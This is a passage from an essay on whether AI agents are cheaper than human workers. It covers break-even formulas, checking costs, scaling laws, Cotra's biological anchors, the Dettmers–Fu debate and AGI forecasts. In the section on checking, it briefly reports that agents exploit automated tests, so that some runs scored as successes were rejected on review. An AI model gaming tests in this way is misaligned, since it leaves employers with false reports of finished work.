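The critic's prices are estimates too. METR's records contain only a total token count, so the critic assumed that agents read as many tokens as they write. That probably overstates the cost, because agents read far more than they write and developers charge less for tokens a model reads. At Anthropic's prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, an even split costs $9 per million. The GitHub Copilot request described earlier, which was nearly all context, would cost about $3 per million.

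Even if Ord were right about the newest models, falling prices would soon make the same work affordable. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. At that rate, o3's $350 an hour would drop below $120 in about five months and below $25 in about a year. Roodman's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so costs for agents doing office work may fall more slowly.

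### The cost of one success

A cost per attempt is not yet a price for finished work, because an employer also pays for the failures. Let *T* be the agent's 50% horizon and *t* the length of a task, both in hours of human work. As before, *w* is the hourly wage and *c* the cost of running the machine on an hour's worth of human work. Suppose the chance of success is 2^(−*t*/*T*), which halves with every additional *T* hours, as it would if the agent ran a constant risk of a fatal mistake throughout the task. Then:

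1. One attempt costs *ct*.
2. If each attempt is an independent draw, one success takes 2^(*t*/*T*) attempts on average.
3. One success therefore costs *ct* × 2^(*t*/*T*), while a person costs *wt*.
4. The two are equal when 2^(*t*/*T*) = *w*/*c*, which gives a break-even length of *t* = *T* log₂(*w*/*c*).

With a horizon of 4 hours, a wage of $120 an hour and a running cost of $3 an hour, the break-even task length is 21.3 hours. An agent would succeed at a task that long once in 40 attempts. Each attempt costs about $64, so a success costs about $2,555, the same as a person would earn for the job.

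The horizon affects the break-even length more than the price does, because the price appears inside a logarithm. Doubling the horizon doubles the break-even length to nearly 43 hours, whereas a tenfold price cut, to $0.30, adds 13 hours. After a tenfold price rise, agents are still cheaper for tasks of up to 8 hours. The wage matters in the same way as the price. At $25 an hour, the break-even length is 12 hours. For Hosu's worker at $2 an hour, there is no break-even length, since even an agent that never failed would cost more.

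The formula is less reliable for very long tasks. It puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, while METR's fits put it at between a quarter and a tenth. METR's curve also falls more slowly for very long tasks. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, that curve gives a break-even length of 156 hours instead of the formula's 21. The estimates differ so much because they depend on the task length at which the success rate falls to one in 40, which METR has too few long tasks to measure well.

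### Checking, and failures that recur

Someone also has to check whether each attempt worked. A good automated test makes this cheap, but agents can exploit the test. Metavert notes that on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes.

If checking an attempt takes a person a fraction *v* of the time the task itself would take, each attempt costs *c* + *vw* per hour of work, and the break-even length becomes *T* log₂(*w*/(*c* + *vw*)). In the example, the break-even length falls from 21.3 hours to 12 if checking takes a tenth of the time, and to about 7.5 if it takes a quarter. Even if tokens were free, checking that takes a tenth of the time would allow a break-even length of only 13.3 hours.

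Retrying also works less well than the formula assumes, because an agent that fails a task once may fail it every time. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

At the same prices, a two-hour task costs $240 for a person and $6 per attempt for the agent. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, one success would cost an average of $12. Suppose instead that the tasks divide as GPT-5's did, with attempts at the mixed third succeeding half the time, and that the employer pays a person after a set number of failures. The cheapest policy is then to give up after five failures, at an average of about $98 per task, mostly wages for the third that the agent could never do.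 That is still well under half the cost of using a person for every task, but about eight times the $12 estimate.

An employer who suspects that failures will recur can let the agent try once and, if it fails, give the task to a person. This saves money on average whenever the chance of success is greater than the cost of an attempt, including checking, divided by the human cost. The break-even task length is the same as with endless retries, but the savings are smaller. The table shows the average saving as a share of the human cost, for a horizon of 4 hours, a wage of $120 and a running cost of $3.

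| Task length | Chance of success | Independent retries | One try, then a person | One try, with checking at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 97% | 82% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 95% | 48% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 90% | 23% | 13% |
| 12 hours | 13% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 hours | 3% | 20% | 1% | −9% |

Tasks near the break-even length are therefore hardly worth automating, and most of the benefit comes from tasks shorter than the horizon. Employers can sometimes avoid this problem by dividing a long task. An AI attempting a 24-hour task whole would succeed once in 64 tries, at $4,608 per success. Dividing the task into six four-hour pieces would reduce the AI's cost to $144. Adding an hour of a person's time per piece, to specify and check it, brings the total to $864, less than a third of the $2,880 that a person would charge for the whole task. METR chooses tasks that are hard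 to divide this way, and much ordinary work is probably similar.

### Why token bills can exceed payroll

Some companies already spend more on AI than on the people who use it. Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia said in April 2026 that his team spent more on computing than on employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices. A person paid $120 an hour costs $960 for an eight-hour day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users used up to $23,000 worth a day.

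We can infer little about the cost ratio from these bills, because they depend on how much work the agents do. A person works on one thing at a time for about eight hours a day. A researcher can run many agents at once, day and night, and OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026), from September, describes researchers doing so in concurrent sessions. At a wage of $120 an hour, agents that cost $2,400 a day are worth the money if they complete the equivalent of at least 20 hours of human work a day, even though they cost more than the researcher.

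At a cost ratio of 3%, $2,400 would pay for attempts at 667 hours of human work. The median researcher probably doesn't get nearly that much useful work from agents every day. Some of the money probably goes to failed attempts and to work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as testing ideas unlikely to succeed. The true ratio for research work may also be well above 3%. List prices overstate the cost to OpenAI, which runs the models itself.

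In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If an attempt costs 2.5% of what a person would cost and checking it costs another 10%, handing over any of this work saves money. If checking costs 25%, the agent has to succeed more than 27.5% of the time, so handing over the coding work no longer saves money.

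A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, far short of the work week in METR's latest results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. It uses an index of benchmark scores to estimate the horizons METR would have found for the models in use. These estimates are 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from requests that nobody could have completed, which METR would leave out of a test. But an employer pays for attempts at those too, so the shorter horizons are better to use in the formula. The example's four hours is closer to what OpenAI observed than METR's work week is.

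### Paid professional work

METR's tasks mostly involve programming and are mostly scored by software. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested agents on a wider range of paid work, using human judges, and produced very different results.

OpenAI's GDPval used 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compared a model's work with a colleague's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI put the cost of the models' work at about a hundredth of the professionals', counting only inference. If a professional had to spend a quarter of the usual time checking the model's work and then redo the failures, using the model would save a little over a fifth of the cost of human work.

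The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including video animation, architecture and game development. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours and cost about $630 on average. The best agent at launch produced work that a client would have accepted on 2.5% of them. At that rate, trying an agent first would have saved money only if the attempt and the checking together cost less than about $16 per project, the price of about three-quarters of an hour of a freelancer's time. Opening and checking the files could take that long, even if the tokens were cheap.

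The difference comes partly from the length of the tasks and the kind of work. GDPval's tasks typically took hours, came with the necessary documents and mostly required a written product. The freelance projects were several times longer and often needed specialised software. They also paid only about $22 an hour, far below Ord's $120, so AI had to cost much less to undercut human workers.

Both results date from when the best agents had horizons of about two hours, so they are out of date as a measure of what agents can do, but the gap between tidy and untidy work remains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments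 less well than people did. Lower token prices would not make models economical for tasks at which they almost never succeed.

### Do present prices cover costs?

A low cost ratio would mean less if developers were selling tokens far below cost. Anthropic's accounts are a useful check because the company earns much of its money from this kind of work. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), a securities filing showed revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. After an operating profit in the second quarter, the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

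On those figures, Anthropic would have had to raise its prices by about 3%, with no loss of sales, to cover its operating costs. That increase would have turned a cost ratio of 3% into 3.1%. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares, and not money spent on running models.

The operating costs also include research, staff and the training of new models, so running the models for customers costs less than the total, though the filing's headline figures do not show how much less. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter, which gives a rough upper limit. Even if all of it had gone on serving customers, it would have been less than 60% of revenue. In terms of the condition for paying, Anthropic's customers pay more than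 *c* on average, and the dispute is over whether the margin covers *F*.

Averages can hide a loss on some customers, and one company's accounts don't represent every developer. But the conclusion about cost would hold even if the estimates were far off. If the true cost of running a model were five times what its users pay, a ratio of 3% would become 15%. In the earlier example, *c* would be $15 instead of $3, and the break-even length would fall from 21.3 hours to 12.

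Anthropic's spending commitments are the greater financial risk. The filing disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The margin on each hour of work will cover these commitments only if the company sells far more hours.

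## The cost of training, and forecasts that rest on scaling

Customers may pay more than a model costs to run and still not cover the fixed cost, *F*. Whether they cover it depends mostly on how much computation it takes to train a model that can do nearly all intellectual work. Suppose a developer rents H100 chips at $3 an hour and gets a fifth of their rated speed. A dollar then buys about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $42 million, one of 10²⁷ costs $4.2 billion, and one of 10³⁰ costs $4.2 trillion, which no company could pay.

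### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to estimate the computation needed is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and estimated how much computation it took to "train" one.

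The simplest estimate, the lifetime anchor, counts the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, gives 10²⁴ FLOP. That much computation cost about $10 million in 2019, according to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). DeepMind had already used a tenth as much computation to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

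Cotra thought 10²⁴ FLOP was far too low because she expected human engineers to build less efficient learners than evolution had, so she multiplied it by about 1,000. She then gave less weight to amounts so small that, if they were enough, some company should already have succeeded. This brought her median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by all our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any one time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The total comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

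Cotra gave most weight to three neural-network anchors, which estimate the cost of training a model about as powerful as a brain. Each multiplies three numbers:

1. The computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra based this on the brain.
2. The number of training examples, which she estimated from the model's size using scaling laws.
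3. The effective horizon length, which is how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one learning to run a company might need months of experience per example. Cotra therefore used a short feedback horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds, a medium one of up to 12 days and a long one of up to 32 years. In another anchor, Cotra assumed that the model would have as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

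The costs in the table use the 2019 price of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight | Cost at 2019 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | $10¹¹ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | $10¹⁵ |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | $10¹⁶ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | $3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | $10²⁰ |
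| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | $10²⁴ |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low. The world's economic output is about $10¹⁴ a year, so only the lifetime anchor was affordable at 2019 prices. The forecast therefore depended on how fast costs would fall. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. From these assumptions, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

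### Objections to reasoning from biology

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argued that the whole method was unsound. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy so differently that the comparison is worthless. Yudkowsky thought they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they know so little about how either one uses it.

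He also expected such estimates to be too high, because developers tend to learn more about building minds over time and then need less computation. Someone who assumed in 2006 that developers would have to repeat evolution would have arrived at a figure above 10⁴⁰. Gradient descent, the usual method of training today's models, later proved to need far less. Cotra's main estimates assumed gradient descent as of 2020, and Yudkowsky thought further discoveries would reduce the computation needed again.

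He supported this by citing earlier forecasts. In a 1988 book, Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations a second by 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive at the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

The comparison with watts goes too far, because training language models with more computation has reliably improved them, whereas giving a computer more electricity does nothing for its software. But we can't infer from this how much computation is enough. Epoch AI more modestly suggests treating the date when brute-force training becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives, since developers may find a cheaper route first.

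*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* argues that Cotra dismissed the lifetime anchor too quickly. She gave it a weight of only 5%, partly because it implied that companies could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. The post replies that companies cannot run an algorithm nobody has discovered. If brains learn by a method very unlike today's neural networks, training could be cheap but impossible until someone discovers that method. The post also rejects the factor of 1,000 added for human engineering, arguing that it counts the same inefficiency twice because Carlsmith's figure already expresses the brain's work as arithmetic on a computer.

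Cotra's evidence for such penalties was also weak. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, noted that it included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are little evidence about the learning algorithms of 2020.

### The anchors and actual models

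OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022, more than the unadjusted lifetime figure. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁶, the computation of 400 human childhoods. No model has changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough to produce that much change with the algorithms developers had.

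But Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, and algorithms have since improved about threefold a year. Over five years that is a factor of 243, so Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is ten times the median for the lifetime anchor and a thousandth of the median for the short-horizon anchor.

The threefold figure comes from *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. Alexander drew on John Crox's review of a 2023 update of Cotra's model by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had both expected "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Developers used 3.6 times as much computation each year as the year before, and better algorithms accounted for the rest.

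Cotra and Davidson were fairly accurate about spending and chip prices. Their main mistake was to expect algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. Cotra had relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this rate because she thought progress would be slower on a transformative model than on a narrow benchmark, and warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain, than on easy ones.

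The error mattered so much because growth compounds. Alexander puts the growth required in the model at about twelve factors of ten, which takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander thinks this partly vindicates Cotra, since correcting one input brings the forecast close to what many people now expect. But agreement with current opinion doesn't confirm the forecast, and nobody has tested the estimates of how much computation is enough. Models have also improved since 2024 by using more computation on each answer, which Cotra's forecast did not include. A forecast that extrapolates growth of 10.7-fold a year is reliable only if developers can sustain that growth.

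### What a scaling law says about cost

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error, called its loss, to its size, data and training computation. A simple version with computation alone is

*L* = *a* × *C*^(−0.05),

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training computation and *a* is a constant. Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about this size to language models in 2020. To lower the loss by 10%, a developer has to multiply *C* by some factor *k* such that *k*^(−0.05) = 0.9. Solving for *k* gives 0.9^(−20), or about 8.2.

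The table covers other reductions. The third column is based on an assumed 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute, and the last on 3.6-fold growth, which counts only extra computation.

| Reduction in loss | Computation needed | Time at 10.7-fold a year | Time at 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times | 1 month | 2 months |
| 5% | 2.8 times | 5 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 8.2 times | 11 months | 20 months |
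| 20% | 87 times | 23 months | 3.5 years |
| 50% | 1 million times | 5.8 years | 10.8 years |

If prices and algorithms stayed the same, a developer with a $1 billion model would have to spend $8.2 billion to lower the loss by 10%, $68 billion to lower it by a further 10%, and $556 billion to do so a third time. More detailed scaling laws include a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. As the loss approaches that constant, the same percentage reduction in total loss becomes even harder.

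Customers do not pay for low loss. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens have little bearing on whether a piece of work is any good. A model's loss falls if it gets better at guessing which synonym an author chose, and also if it gets better at predicting the step that makes a proof valid, but only the second improvement is worth much to a mathematician.

Small improvements can also make a big difference to long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole job 13% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. A product that was useless to an employer might become useful even though the loss barely changed. Conversely, a shop that is already happy with the product descriptions a model writes gains nothing from a model with lower loss.

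At the recent growth rate of effective compute, the formula implies that loss falls by about 11% a year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue, by contrast, grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Although much of that growth came from wider adoption, the comparison shows that a loss curve is a poor guide to what developers can earn.

### Dettmers's argument that scaling is nearly over

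Tim Dettmers is sceptical of human-level AI but enthusiastic about AI at work. Dettmers (2026), in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, describes how a small team built a competitive coding agent, starting with only 32 GPUs. Anyone can reproduce its baseline version for $500. In another post that month he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. His objection in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, from December 2025, is to the expectation that scaling will carry such systems all the way to human level. It has five premises:

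1. Moving data, rather than doing arithmetic, dominates the cost of computation.
2. Linear progress needs exponential resources.
3. GPUs no longer improve meaningfully.
4. Scaling therefore has one or perhaps two years left.
5. AI that can do everything people do must also do physical work.

The premise about moving data comes from chip design. Shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic much more than that of moving data. For example, processors have several caches, small memories near the arithmetic circuits. They all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have further to travel. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily make a chip capable of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 10,000 times an H100's rating, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough. He also considers the transformer, the design behind most language models, close to physically optimal.

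Events in 2026 support his emphasis on memory. The research firm IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, and it expects the average price of a smartphone to rise about 29% this year (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). But the price of every token already includes the cost of moving data, so that cost may limit how much cheaper AI gets, but it does not add to the current price of AI work.

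To support the claim that exponential resources produce only linear progress, Dettmers cites particle physics, where experiments costing billions have mostly ruled out theories. He also argues that ideas within a field overlap, so each new one adds less. The scaling law has exactly this relationship between resources and progress if progress means lower loss. But METR's time horizons have grown seven- to tenfold a year, about as fast as effective compute, so for someone who buys work by the hour, exponential resources have so far produced exponential gains.

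Dettmers says GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. He attributes later gains to features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory, specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, and numbers stored in 16, then 8, then 4 bits. Using the earlier ratings and rental prices, a B200 delivers 35% more FLOP/s per dollar than an H100 and 57% more per watt. These gains are worthwhile but far too small to sustain 3.6-fold growth a year.

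The deadline follows from this. While chips were improving quickly, developers could use exponentially more computation without spending exponentially more money. If chips stopped improving and training computation kept growing 3.6-fold a year, a $1 billion training run would cost $13 billion after two years, $47 billion after three and $168 billion after four. If chips instead improved by 35% a year, the $168 billion run would come only about a year later. Dettmers may be wrong about the exact date, but growth at the recent rate cannot continue for long.

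Even if training budgets stopped rising, developers could still profit by selling the models they have, finding new uses for them and improving their algorithms. Dettmers's argument is relevant to Hosu's only if the models that exist when scaling stops are too weak or too expensive to do most intellectual work.

The premise about physical work is mostly a matter of definition. Dettmers argues that physical work makes up the largest part of the economy, that data from the physical world is too expensive to collect, and that specialised machines already outperform general-purpose robots in factories. He would rather spend two minutes unloading a dishwasher than buy a robot to do it. He may be right about robots, but a machine doesn't need a body to do accounting, law or mathematics.

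### Fu's reply

Fu replied a week later in Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) that the best training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' rated arithmetic capacity, and that inference often uses less than 10%. He expects gains from better software and from training with 4-bit numbers. He also calls models a lagging indicator of hardware, because developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips and had not yet made full use of clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest ones.

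Using all of a chip's rated speed instead of 20% would multiply training computation by five, which would lower the loss by about 8% under the scaling law above. Even the tenfold gain that Fu hopes for equals about one year of recent growth in effective compute. Dettmers could reasonably say that developers can make such a gain only once.

Fu's argument is stronger for inference, since doubling the utilization of the same chips halves the hardware cost of each token. This lowers *c* directly and does not depend on any scaling law. But Dettmers's point about memory still applies, so some capacity will probably stay unused.

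Fu and Dettmers largely agree that what matters is usefulness and wide adoption, according to the notes to their January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast. Fu said agents could already help write GPU kernels, the highly optimised programs he specialises in, and Dettmers's advice was to "use agents or be left behind".

### How the predictions have fared

Dettmers called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive and suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, but results from 2026 count against that suggestion. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours between March and October. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Dettmers had argued that even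 a superintelligence would fill gaps in capability without extending the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with a proof that had eluded mathematicians since 1859.

Better algorithms, reinforcement learning and more computation per answer all contributed to these results, so they don't show that larger training runs were responsible. Also, Dettmers's deadline for scaling is the end of 2027, and he predicts that engineers will run out of ways to improve whole racks of chips by then. In January 2026, Nvidia announced its Rubin hardware, promising up to ten times lower inference cost per token than the B200's generation. Even part of that reduction would be evidence that hardware is still getting cheaper to use, though Dettmers had allowed for some gains from combining chips more efficiently.

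His warning to the leading laboratories has held up better. He argued that their data centres could lose value quickly if rivals made advances in software, if small firms learned to run open-weight models efficiently, or if customers switched to other makers' chips. By December 2026, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed ones, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Such strong competition makes it harder for any developer to recover *F*. It also lowers prices, which brings cost parity closer for buyers of AI work.

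### Ord on reinforcement learning

Developers usually pre-train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The computation used for reinforcement learning has grown rapidly since late 2024. In two 2025 essays, Ord examined how much this extra computation improves models.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares how much a model can learn from pre-training and from reinforcement learning. In pre-training the model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. The paper estimates that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information for the same computation.

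In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used charts that OpenAI had published for its o1 model. His reasoning went as follows:

1. Using 100 times as much computation per answer raised o1's score on AIME, the school mathematics contest, from about 20% to 80%. A similar gain from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training, the square of 100.
2. Other researchers had estimated that 100 times as much pre-training, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, is worth about 1,000 times as much computation per answer.
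3. To match such a step through reinforcement learning alone, a developer would therefore need about 1,000², or a million, times as much of it.

Reinforcement learning seemed cheap at first because developers had used so little of it. If it makes up 1% of the cost of training, using ten times as much raises the total by 9%. Once it makes up half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord also thought that much of the benefit came from teaching models to reason at greater length, which costs money every time someone uses the model. Reinforcement learning therefore adds to *c* as well as to *F*.

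One reply is that bits are a poor measure of what a model learns. Whether a program works is a single bit, but that bit may matter more to a customer than thousands of bits about an author's choice of words. Another reply is that the charts describe one model from 2024, and developers keep improving their methods. The fall in prices that Roodman measured suggests that these improvements have so far outweighed the poor returns. Even if both replies are right, reinforcement learning may still improve models mainly on tasks a computer can score.

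### What the money shows

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

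To recover all $3 trillion from AI work at the earlier example's margin of $20 an hour, the companies would have to sell 150 billion hours, or 75 million work-years. Over ten years, that is the work of 7.5 million full-time employees, or 30 million if the margin is $5 an hour. These numbers are large but not absurd for the world economy. They are only a rough guide, because the commitments also pay for running models and for ordinary computing, and because companies can earn money from AI through advertising and other products.

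Spending is not growing fast enough to sustain the recent growth in training computation. Four of the companies, all except Oracle, plan to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, on the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). That is 1.8 times the roughly $410 billion they invested in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. To increase training computation 3.6-fold, developers would also have to get twice as much computation per dollar or devote a much larger share of their chips to training. Shortages make both harder. The International Energy Agency says that delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, are limiting growth.

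Under the scaling law, algorithms that improved threefold a year would lower the loss by 10% in about two years, even if computation stopped growing. But algorithmic progress might slow too, because researchers need computation to test new ideas.

The $3 trillion is evidence of what executives and investors believe, and they have good reason to study the question. The investment doesn't prove that human-level AI is feasible or would be profitable. A company might invest because it expects good returns from systems well short of human level, or because it fears losing customers to a rival. Investors have also lost money on railways and fibre-optic networks that worked well.

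A lack of investment is also weak evidence about what nobody has tried, because investors respond to what developers have shown they can do. Cotra treated the fact that no company had spent up to $1 billion on a transformative model by 2020 as evidence against the lifetime anchor. Companies now spend far more than that on AI, mainly because their models improved and customers paid for them.

### Current forecasts

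Many researchers now expect human-level AI much sooner than Cotra did in 2020. By 2022, Cotra herself had moved her estimate to 2040. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can.

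| Forecaster | Forecast | Must it be cheap? | Must it do physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 50% by 2052 | Training must be affordable | No |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) | 0.4% by 2043 | Yes, $25 an hour | Yes |
| Dettmers (2025) | Never | Yes | Yes |
| Hassabis (2026) | Within two to three years | No | No |
| Legg (2026) | 65% before 2028 | No | No |

Some of the disagreement therefore comes from definitions. Hassabis and Legg could be right about what AI will be able to do by 2028, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could also be right that machines will not do nearly all jobs, including physical ones, for $25 an hour by 2043. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, so their forecasts call for some caution, but they can see unreleased models that outside forecasters cannot.

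Neither of them forecasts a price. If the systems they predict arrive on time but need enormous amounts of computation for each task, the first ones could cost more than the people they match. That would probably not last long, because the cost of a given level of performance has been falling so quickly. At Roodman's rate, a system that cost $1,000 an hour when it appeared would cost less than $25 about a year and a half later.

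## Whether more minds would be worth paying for

A machine worker that costs less than a person is still a bad purchase if another worker would have nothing useful to do. Hosu's third premise is that extra minds would add little, and this could be true no matter how cheap machines become.

Hosu observed that nobody complains of a severe shortage of humans, and that few people would suggest vastly higher birth rates as a way to improve the future. Hosu asked why artificial brains would help if a world of 70 billion people would not be much better off than one of 7 billion. Hosu also argued that if mental work were in such demand, its price should be soaring, and hundreds of millions of people with average brains should not have trouble finding jobs.

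Hosu also thinks technology advances when people use old tools to build better ones. Bronze Age smiths could not make steel because they couldn't reach the temperature needed, get the right mix of iron and carbon, or mine and trade for the materials. Without the physicist Max Planck, someone else would probably have made the same discoveries a few years later, and if Planck had been born among Stone Age hunter-gatherers, he might have become a clever hunter. Someone who wants a better battery today has to wait while factories build the tools for better factories. Materials are also scarce, and their owners may prefer to use them for something else. Hosu accepts that a superintelligent machine would help, but expects it to run into the same bottlenecks as people.

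The longest reply on LessWrong argued that ten times as many brains would achieve significantly more, though not ten times as much. It added that machines could be faster, cheaper, cleverer or better at teamwork than people. The commenter agreed that the speed of factory robots or DNA synthesis would eventually limit machines, but saw a lot of room for improvement before then. Another commenter thought Hosu overrated tools compared with know-how, since some forest peoples can walk naked into the jungle and come out days later with clothes, weapons and food. Hosu answered that a machine would have to run experiments to gain new knowledge, and that these might be too slow or expensive for it to be more than a slightly better scientist than a person.

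Unemployment is weak evidence for Hosu's view, much weaker than the argument about tools. People can be out of work because they live in the wrong place or lack a particular skill, but a developer can copy a trained model to wherever there is work.

### Ten times as many minds

Economists would state this disagreement as a choice between production functions, which are formulas for how much an economy produces from its inputs. Let *K* be capital (tools, buildings and machinery) and *L* be labour, and set both to 1 at the start, so that output is also 1. A standard choice is the Cobb-Douglas function,

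output = *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6,

in which workers receive 60% of income. Ten times as much labour raises output to 10^0.6, or about 4. The alternative is a function in which the inputs complement each other, so that each is of little use without the other:

output = 1/(0.4/*K* + 0.6/*L*).

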